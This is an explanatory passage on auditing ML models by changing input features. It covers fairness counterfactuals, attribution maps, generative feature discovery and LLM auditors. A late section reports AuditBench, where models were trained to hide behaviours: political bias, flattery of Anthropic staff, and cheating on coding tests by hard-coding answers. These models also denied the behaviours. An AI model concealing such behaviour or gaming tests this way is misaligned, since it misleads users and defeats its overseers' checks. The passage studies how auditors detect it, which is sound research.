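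The same question arises for the loan. If the applicant had belonged to the other racial group, she would probably have lived somewhere else, so perhaps the auditor should have changed her postcode along with her race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the problem is the idea of changing sex or race on its own. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with one arrow from sex to admission and another route from sex through choice of department to admission. A single-feature test isolates the direct arrow by holding the department fixed.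 One imagines that everybody applies to mathematics, and compares admissions when every form is marked "male" with admissions when every form is marked "female".

Their argument against it runs roughly as follows.

1. A causal diagram treats each arrow as a separate mechanism that one could change while leaving the others as they are. This property is called modularity.
2. Modularity requires "sex" to be something that exists apart from the things it supposedly causes. It would have to be a bodily trait that kept its present social meaning even if men and women had always chosen the same subjects.
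3. Social categories are not like this, because the supposed effects are partly what the category consists of. August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere; it is part of summer. Likewise, belief in the Pope's authority is not an effect of some separate thing called being Catholic. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, but a modular diagram assumes that it would.
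4. The same social facts explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes, because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and perhaps cruel. But attached earlobes mean nothing in our society. If people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different matter.
5. So a test that holds these social facts fixed removes much of what made sex or race a concern in the first place, and its result cannot settle whether a practice is discriminatory.

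Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can describe a Catholic who never goes to Mass and see how a decision-maker responds. A loan formula will likewise return a score for any combination of inputs. They object to how the results are interpreted. If living in certain neighbourhoods is part of what race means in a city, a lender who penalises those neighbourhoods is acting on race, even if switching the recorded race leaves the score unchanged.

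The argument depends most on its third premise, which is hard to apply. The authors say that they do not explore how to decide which features make up a category, and they allow that papal infallibility may turn out not to be one of them. An auditor who accepts the whole argument still doesn't know whether to count income, postcode or lipstick as part of a category. The authors propose drawing diagrams of what a category consists of, so that people can argue about this openly, but they say that a moral theory is still needed to decide which practices are wrong. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes these diagrams, called constitutive models, as a possible solution to the problems with causal models. But they only give an auditor something to debate and do not replace the test.

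### Choosing what changes with race

Causal diagrams can do more than hold everything fixed. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard called counterfactual fairness, under which a change of race also changes whatever depends on race. It requires that, for a person with features x in group a, and for any other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y. Here A is the group and Ŷ is the system's prediction. The notation A←a′ means that one sets the group to a′ and recalculates everything downstream of it in the diagram. In words, given all that we know about this person, the prediction should have been just as likely if she had belonged to another group.

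To apply this, the auditor first uses the person's known features to estimate the background facts that the diagram leaves unobserved. The auditor then sets her race to the other value and works out what her other features would have been. In the loan example, the diagram has an arrow from race to postcode. Most members of group A would have had a different postcode flag in group B, so their scores would have been 0.3 higher, and the formula fails this test even though it passed the single-feature test.

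Path-specific versions let the change pass along some arrows and block it on others. A lender might argue that income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, even if racial inequality affects incomes. The auditor could then keep the applicant's income fixed and let only the postcode change.

This makes the assumptions explicit, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann welcome, but two auditors with different diagrams can get different results from the same system. Experiments on the system cannot show which diagram is right, because the diagrams describe society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's deeper objection remains, since a diagram still treats race and neighbourhood as separate things.

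Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, partly agrees with each side. Writing about experiments on human decision-makers, he rejects the assumption that an effect of race must be defined with all else held equal. For example, researchers studying how prosecutors read arrest files could compare a Black and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. They could also compare a Black person arrested in Brownsville with a white person arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. Leavitt argues that both comparisons give well-defined effects of race. The first does because who counts as white depends on real or presumed descent, so a white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white.

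He calls the first kind of comparison the all-else-equal effect. The within-race effect is the average decision across the files typical of one group minus the average across those typical of the other. Mixed effects hold some features equal and let others vary. All of these effects are easy to calculate for the postcode formula. Suppose the average income is 0.4 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and repayment histories are the same.

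| What varies with race | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.24 |
| Postcode and income | 0.32 |

Each number is correct for the same formula. Whether the lender is discriminating, and by how much, depends on whether postcode and income are acceptable grounds for a loan decision. The largest gap includes 0.08 that comes from income, so it is not automatically the right one.

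The choice also changed the result when Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, which bears on whether Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate. He found no detectable preference with all else equal, but a positive one when he let the associated traits differ. He also shows that when groups have little in common, holding everything else equal can make a comparison depend heavily on people who are unusual for their group. For example, if few white people are arrested in Brownsville and few Black people on the Upper East Side, any comparison at a shared location has this problem.

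Leavitt suggests looking to law or ethics to make the choice, as researchers on American healthcare already do, and doesn't claim that it can be made with statistics. Those researchers think differences in medical need justify differences in treatment, so they hold health equal and let socio-economic status vary by race. An auditor could likewise hold income equal if lending law allowed lenders to rely on it. But the auditor can only choose what to hold equal when the features are separate entries. Changing the name on a file from Connor to DeShawn may change what the prosecutor assumes about the person's neighbourhood as well as their race, and the researcher cannot control which assumptions change. Similarly, when an image generator is asked to change a person's gender, what else changes depends largely on the pictures it was trained on.

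### Editing a named attribute

A common kind of image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. To edit a photograph, the auditor first finds the vector z whose picture comes closest to it. They also need a direction d for the attribute, such as glasses. They can find it from labelled faces in the same way as a concept activation vector, but here they can turn the result back into a picture. The edited face is the picture that the generator makes from

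z′ = z + αd

where α controls how far to go.

Even the first step, reconstructing the image with a generative model, can change it. In one example from Goldwasser and Hooker, a digit classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0 and gave it only a 0.15 probability of being a 6. Reconstructing the image without editing it raised this to 0.27, and the finished edit raised it to 0.70. Comparing the edited image with the original would attribute the full increase of 0.55 to the edit, although 0.12 of it came from the reconstruction, so the edited image should be compared with the reconstructed one. With some faces, the reconstruction visibly changed the person's profile, eyes or hair.

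Edits also leak into other attributes. If most of the people wearing lipstick in the labelled photographs are women, the direction for gender will point partly towards lipstick. Goldwasser and Hooker's attribute predictors offer a way to measure this. For each attribute a, with predictor gₐ, original image x and edited image x′, they calculate

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a

For a yes-or-no attribute, the range is 1, so if the predicted probability of lipstick drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is −0.8. An auditor who meant to change only gender can read the scores for the other attributes as leakage.

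When Goldwasser and Hooker altered faces until a gender classifier changed its answer, the attributes that changed most on average, out of 26, were lipstick, heavy make-up, facial hair, arched eyebrows and wavy hair. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the earlier dispute, since someone who thinks make-up is part of how our society marks gender may want it to change. In another of their examples, the edit cut a person's hair short, but the scores did not reflect this because the data set has no label for hair length. The predictors can also detect changes that did not happen. One trained on photographs where lipstick and other signs of femininity go together may predict less lipstick when only the jaw has changed.

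A simpler measure is the average number of attributes that an edit changes. Bender and colleagues mention it among earlier work on the same collection of celebrity faces. A low number is good only if the auditor wants everything else to stay the same. The measure also counts a change of hat and a change of skin tone equally.

### Changing a property by degrees

Newer editors take instructions in ordinary language, such as "make the fur darker". Many use diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the instruction (e_text) and once without it (e_none), and combines the estimates:

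e = e_none + s × (e_text − e_none)

Raising s makes the edit stronger. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), Penzel and Denzler use this to turn one before-and-after comparison into a series of pictures. They run the audited model on each picture and calculate, roughly, the average size of the change in its output between steps. To check that the changes are more than noise, they shuffle the pictures 10,000 times and see how often a random order gives as high an average.

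They explain the advantage with an imagined age classifier. As a young person's hair goes from brown to grey, the classifier may become less sure that the person is young. When the hair turns fully white, it may become sure again, because young people bleach their hair. If the probability of "young" went from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and back to 0.9, comparing the first picture with the last would show no effect, even though hair colour had changed the output at every step.

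To create a test with a known answer, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on dark cats and light dogs, another on light cats and dark dogs, and the third on an ordinary mixture. They then gradually darkened the fur in an image of a light-coloured dog. Both biased networks switched to the animal that had dark fur in their training images, while the unbiased one still classified the image as a dog. For comparison, they used the same editor to darken the background. In all three networks, the scores for fur were at least ten times higher than those for the background, so the editor's general effect on the image is unlikely to explain the result.

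For this one dog, though, the biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110, barely above the unbiased network's 0.0099. The unbiased network may have used fur colour a little, or the edit may have changed something else that made the dog look more like a cat. The difference was clearer when they lightened the fur in all the test pictures of dark cats. The biased networks then averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031, and the unbiased one averaged 0.0015. The shuffling test was less useful for telling the networks apart, because even the tiny background effects came out as significant.

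They also checked how well the score predicts whether an edit will change the model's answer. It was right 84% and 82% of the time for the two biased networks. The best of the six older methods they compared, covering the image one patch at a time, was right about 67% of the time for each network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they calculate the score from the model's outputs on the same series of edits whose effect it has to predict. But it suggests that a map of important regions is a poor substitute for changing the property itself.

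The cleanest results came from changes that needed no generator. In a public archive of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear next to harmless moles. The patches are a spurious signal because they predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Penzel and Denzler pasted such patches into pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and gradually made them more opaque. One network, trained on data that included patches, changed its prediction from "melanoma" to "harmless" as the patches appeared. Its score was 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for the same type of network trained without patches. A patch has clear edges and can be added without redrawing the mole, so there is little doubt about what changed. Gender in a photograph is harder to change in isolation.

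A test's result may also depend on when the developer stopped training. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to recognise young faces and measured how grey hair in one photograph affected the networks' output after each of 100 rounds of training. In some networks the effect rose and fell sharply even in late rounds. The two versions they looked at most closely classified the unedited photograph correctly throughout, so the usual accuracy measure would not have revealed the difference.

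When a generator makes the edits, the main safeguard is that a person can look at the pictures and check that the right property changed. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that some edits fail. A visual check will catch a dog that has turned into a cat, but not changes to fine patterns that networks can use and people cannot see. Somebody must also suspect that a property such as fur colour or skin patches matters before the method can measure its effect, and they suggest combining it with methods that search for properties nobody has proposed.

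## Features nobody thought to test

Penzel and Denzler knew that fur colour mattered to two of their networks because they had chosen the training pictures to make it matter. An auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have that knowledge. They can list features that worry them, such as race, age or the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and test each one. Even if every test gives a null result, the model may depend on something that isn't on the list.

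The single-feature test is for confirming a suspicion that the model uses a particular feature. Discovering a feature is a different job, because the auditor starts with the model and has to find out what it uses.

### What a list of null results leaves open

An auditor can test the loan formula completely by changing each of its three inputs in turn and watching the score, because the formula only adds them up. But a feature can be any property of the input, and the number of possible properties grows much faster than the number of inputs. A form with three yes-or-no boxes can be completed in eight ways. Every way of sorting those eight completed forms into two groups is a property that a model could respond to, and there are 127 of them. With ten boxes, the number of properties has 308 digits. Most of these properties are absurd and no model would learn them, but nobody could test all the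 sensible ones for a photograph made of 150,528 numbers.

How much comfort an auditor can take from null results depends on how good the list was. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the model relies on something improper. Suppose also that, if it does, her list of 20 suspects has a 70% chance of including the culprit. She tests all 20 without error and gets 20 null results. The chance that the model is at fault is now

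0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.17

If her list had only a 10% chance of including the culprit, the same calculation gives 0.375, so the audit has barely changed anything. She sees the same 20 null results in both cases, so she can't tell from them which case she is in.

### Planting a fault and hiding it from the auditor

Attribution methods seem to let an auditor find features that matter without naming them in advance. They score every pixel for its share in the output and display the scores as a map. If the map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, the auditor has discovered that the label matters.

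In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works for someone who doesn't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

The researchers planted spurious signals in training images to create models with known faults. The networks had to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The signals were a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared with only one class. For example, the researchers added the tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so a network could learn to recognise that class by the tag alone.

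They then had to check that the network really had learned this. For a signal s that goes with class j, they define the spurious score as

P( f(x with s added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

To score a signal for class j, they take images that lack the signal and that the model puts in other classes, add the signal, and measure the fraction that move to class j. If 160 hand X-rays start outside the pre-puberty class and adding the tag moves 144 of them into it, the score is 0.9. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

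The spurious score is a single-feature test repeated over many images. It works here because the experimenters had arranged for all four assumptions to hold. They had a name for the signal, they could add it without redrawing the hand, they knew to test it because they had planted it, and it was enough to change the answer by itself. The score still has the test's usual weakness, because a "normal" model ignores three particular signals but could still rely on something else, such as the type of scanner. Adebayo and colleagues mention that an earlier hip-fracture network had learned that shortcut.

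The four attribution methods tested all start from the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. The simplest method uses these rates directly. SmoothGrad averages them over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative contributions as it works backwards through the network.

The researchers compared maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and two random ones score close to 0. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three main comparisons:

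- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the spurious model's map of an ordinary image, against the normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the auditor.
- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of an image containing the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal model looks guilty.

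For the hand X-rays, the average values were as follows.

| Comparison | Tag, Guided Backprop | Tag, other three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop | Blur, other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.13 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Unknown signal | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.64 | 0.24–0.29 |
| False alarm | 0.68 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.49 |

An auditor who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will usually see it highlighted on the map. The blur is much harder to see, even for someone looking for it. A highlighted tag also doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers compared the normal model's maps of tagged hand X-rays with the ideal map for a model that used only the tag, and got similarity scores between 0.46 and 0.61. So the maps partly highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it.

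Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal that the auditor doesn't know about. The 0.75 for Guided Backprop and the tag supports this. The other three methods fit the conclusion less well, because their scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the spurious and normal models produced noticeably different maps. I would attribute the conclusion to the fact that an auditor normally has only one model and no clean version to compare it with.

 

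Concept activation vectors had the same difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues defined six concepts for the hand X-rays, each a region that a radiologist inspects to judge a child's age, such as the wrist or a row of finger joints. When they tested only these six, they found no significant difference between the spurious models and the normal ones. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method detected the spurious model's reliance on it, but this did not work for the blur. They also tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept, so that nobody has to propose any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

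The last kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the model's answer for a new image. If the new image and the most influential training images all have tags, the auditor may notice the pattern. But the auditor has to start with a tagged image. A common check on these rankings is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the new one. Spurious models did better on this check than normal models, so passing it could give an auditor false confidence.

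### What people made of the explanations

The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant assessed dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend them for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. These were the median ratings:

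| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been warned. That is a little harsh, since unwarned participants with maps or concept scores rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. But the lower rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital would probably not reject a network because its reviewers felt neutral about it.

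### Information that people cannot see in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence that a model is spurious even when people fail to notice it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model or a normal one.

The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the planted signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different random starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

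| Images and signal | Integrated Gradients maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

With the 3D shapes, the classifier could almost always identify the spurious models from the maps. It was right at least 98% of the time even for images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign in the maps that a person could use.

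They also found a problem with the similarity measures in the earlier study. On a toy task, they compared ideal maps, which highlighted exactly what each model used, with maps of pure random noise. The unknown-signal measure was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. The new score was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise, correctly showing that the noise contained no information. It is therefore hard to conclude much in either direction from the earlier study's similarity values, including the weak similarity between the maps of the spurious and normal hand X-ray models.

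The reply shows that a planted signal can change a model's explanations in ways that a computer can detect but people can't see. It doesn't give an auditor a way to discover an unknown signal. The classifier was trained on 140 labeled models, and the spurious ones all relied on the same signal as the models it was later tested on. Anyone who could assemble that training set would already know which signal to suspect, and could add it to some images and see whether the model's answers changed.

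### Letting a generator propose the features

A generative model can help people discover features because it can produce changes that nobody asked for. The image editors in the previous section start with a named attribute, such as grey hair. Researchers can also start with the classifier, search for realistic changes that affect its output, and then ask people what those changes are.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, do this with a system called StylEx. They proceed roughly as follows:

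1. They train a classifier for a medical task and check that it performs well on new images.
2. They train an image generator to reconstruct the same kind of image. During training, they penalise it if the classifier responds differently to the reconstruction than to the original, which pushes the generator to preserve whatever the classifier uses.
3. A program raises and lowers each of the numbers from which the generator builds a picture, one at a time, and records how the classifier's output changes.
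4. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looks at pictures in which one of the most influential numbers goes up or down. The panel describes what changes and suggests why it might matter.
5. Researchers test these suggestions against earlier findings or in new studies.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of an eye a 0.30 probability of showing a patient with low haemoglobin. Raising number 41 changes this to 0.52, while raising number 87 changes it to 0.33. The program counts a photograph only if the output moves by more than 0.15, so this one counts towards number 41. If 400 of 1,000 photographs count towards number 41, it goes near the top of the list, although nobody yet knows what it controls. By then the program has run thousands of single-feature tests on unnamed features.

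Lang and colleagues applied the method to eight tasks, using photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Some of the classifiers responded to familiar signs. The cataract classifier responded to the spokes that one type of cataract forms in the lens, and the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to an enlarged heart.

Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. An auditor choosing features to test might have included age and sex, but probably not make-up. The panel's explanation was that low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. The classifier's estimated probability that the patient was female also rose with the eyeliner.

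In chest X-rays, the exposure of the image affected whether the classifier labelled it abnormal. The panel suspected that portable X-ray machines were the reason. Hospitals often use them for patients too ill to move, and their images vary more in quality. In eye photographs, a pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar. This was surprising because blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

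The method gives good evidence that a change in the picture moves the classifier's output, since the program measures this directly. The panel's explanations are much less certain. Lang and colleagues call them hypotheses and stress that the method was not designed to show causation. Four of the eight classifiers also fell short of the researchers' guideline of roughly 0.8 accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. Explaining a weak classifier may teach doctors little about the disease, though it can still help an auditor understand what the classifier is doing.

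The selection may also miss some features. To avoid unrealistic pictures, the researchers dropped changes that moved the classifier's output in opposite directions. This could exclude a real feature that raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others.

### Five melanoma classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a similar approach to audit five classifiers that other people had designed to distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Two were the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two came from academic research, and the fifth was the researchers' own copy of a competition winner's design.

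They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, one of ordinary photographs and one of close-ups taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument. From each original, the generator made two new pictures, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these with each other avoids the reconstruction problem that Goldwasser and Hooker ran into, because any distortion the generator adds to every picture should appear in both.

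Unlike StylEx, this generator may change several things at once. The researchers therefore modified its training to discourage changes that had no effect on the classifier. Two dermatologists then worked independently through thousands of pairs of pictures in random order, without knowing which picture the classifier had labeled malignant. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words, so they were not limited to a preset list of features.

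The most common difference was the darkness of the growth, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Darker growths usually made a "malignant" classification more likely, as they would for a dermatologist. The surrounding skin also affected the classifiers, though the researchers found no medical literature that treats most of these differences as signs of melanoma. Hair in the close-ups usually went with a benign classification. Two classifiers were more likely to output "benign" when the skin had pronounced grooves. Pinker skin shifted some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant".

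In the ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with a malignant prediction for all five classifiers. This association was most prominent for the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The generated pictures can't separate the effect of the patient's skin tone from that of poor lighting or camera settings, because a generator may change them together. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, partly because camera makers have often designed for light skin.

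To check the finding about pinkness, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 close-ups without using a generator and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved the output of DeepDerm, an academic classifier, towards "benign" and Scanoma's towards "malignant", as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change in any classifier's output was 0.17. This was an ordinary single-feature test, but the researchers knew to run it only because they had noticed the colour through the generator's images.

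The researchers could not confirm most of the other findings this way. Changing an image's colour is easy, but they say no existing technique can reliably add an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. How often the dermatologists noted a difference is also a poor guide to how much it affects the classifier, because they can miss a subtle change that has a large effect and may often note an obvious one that has a small effect.

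### What a generator can miss

A generator can reveal only the features it has learned to draw. StylEx works well on images taken in a standard way, such as chest X-rays, but Lang and colleagues expect it to struggle with photographs that vary widely in background, distance and pose. Generators also have difficulty with rare features. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of patches, which seldom appeared in the skin photographs they examined. Penzel and Denzler pasted the same kind of patch beside melanomas and found that it pushed one network towards "harmless". An audit based on a generator could miss that fault, even though a person who suspected the patches could find it in an afternoon.

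Someone also has to recognise what has changed. The panel working with StylEx saw some changes clearly in the animations but could not describe or explain them. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may hide patterns peculiar to AI systems. If a generator reproduced one of the faint patterns that image classifiers can use but people can't see, a dermatologist might attribute the change in the classifier's output to a difference they could see, such as slightly pinker skin.

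A search that finds nothing alarming is still a null result. It is probably more informative than 20 null results from a list that an auditor thought up, because the search draws its candidates from the classifier's behaviour. It raises the chance, in the earlier calculation, that the list includes the culprit, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Using a language model as the auditor

Another way to get more hypotheses is to let a language model investigate. Liu and Yang (2026) tried this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using models that predict patients' outcomes after a stroke. These models take 25 named inputs, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness, so they are much easier to investigate than models that take photographs.

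One study trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made three faulty copies of each. The first copy underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, by enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 27%. The second reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit made-up patients and see the predictions, but could not see inside the models.

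GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs on faulty models. The three failures all involved the same faulty model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. However, the instructions had told GPT-6 Astra to look for these three kinds of fault. A program the researchers wrote for the purpose, which also used a list of known risk factors, found all 24 faults. Liu and Yang point out that their study doesn't show what the language model would find if nobody told it which kinds of fault to look for.

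GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted fault. A human auditor would have to sort through these reports, although GPT-6 Astra listed the planted fault first in all but one of the runs where it found it.

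### Hidden behaviour in language models

When the audited system is a language model, the list of features to test has no obvious end. Its behaviour could depend on the topic, the user's employer, the language of the question or how long the conversation has lasted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to compare ways of finding out what a model's behaviour depends on. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

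The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated a model for a while and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran each combination 16 times. These were some of the overall success rates:

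| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports of test conversations from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many automatically written openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

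More access to the model did not reliably lead to better results. The three best tools need control over only the model's input text. Tools that read or alter its activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. On the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had more effective training against confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

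Looking inside a model can still help an auditor work out what to test. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when somebody discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, an auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret. The tool showed components related to AI regulation, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy.

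Often, though, the agent had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. For this model, the same tool showed components related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one among so many possibilities.

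Both steps worked on the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found the flattery by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When a different tool made the model write messages as the user, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent the idea to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, which is close to a single-feature test on the user's employer. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

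These success rates may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours created by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. However, a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools. The scoring also counts only the planted behaviour as correct, so an agent that discovered a real quirk of the original Llama model would get no credit.

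## Why changing one feature at a time misses joint causes

An auditor can cleanly change a feature that helped produce a decision and still see no change in the decision. This happens when something else in the input was enough to produce the same decision, or when the feature works only together with another one that is missing. Both can happen even in a rule that fits on one line.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

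The single-feature test uses an idea of causation that the philosopher David Lewis worked out in 1973. One event depends counterfactually on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis judged what would have happened without the second event by considering the possible worlds that lack it but otherwise differ least from ours.

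Lewis thought counterfactual dependence was sufficient for causation but not necessary. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, although her throw obviously caused it.

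This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. If the two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, it is overdetermination, in which each cause would have been enough alone. Lewis thought people's judgements about overdetermination were too unclear to use for testing a theory. An auditor's problem is more practical, because changing one feature at a time shows no effect in either case.

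Lewis tried to handle preemption by looking for a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin taking aim, since the second would have shot instead. But once her bullet is in the air, he has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her taking aim. This doesn't work for Suzy because Billy's rock is already on its way, so at every point in her rock's flight, the bottle would have shattered without it.

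An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot tell preemption from overdetermination. In both cases, the bottle shatters if either child throws a rock, and stays intact if neither does. To find out whose rock broke it, someone has to watch the rocks. In a neural network, this means examining the activations. Researchers who have done so have found backup components that take over when another component stops working.

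### Four features and no single change that matters

Suppose a lender's system refuses anyone who has a flagged postcode or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. The system would still refuse her if an auditor removed only the postcode flag or only the missed payment, because the other would remain. Testing each feature separately therefore shows no effect, even though the decision depends only on these two features.

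Another lender refuses only applicants who have both a flagged postcode and a missed payment. It approves an applicant at (0,0), who has neither, and adding either one alone doesn't change that decision.

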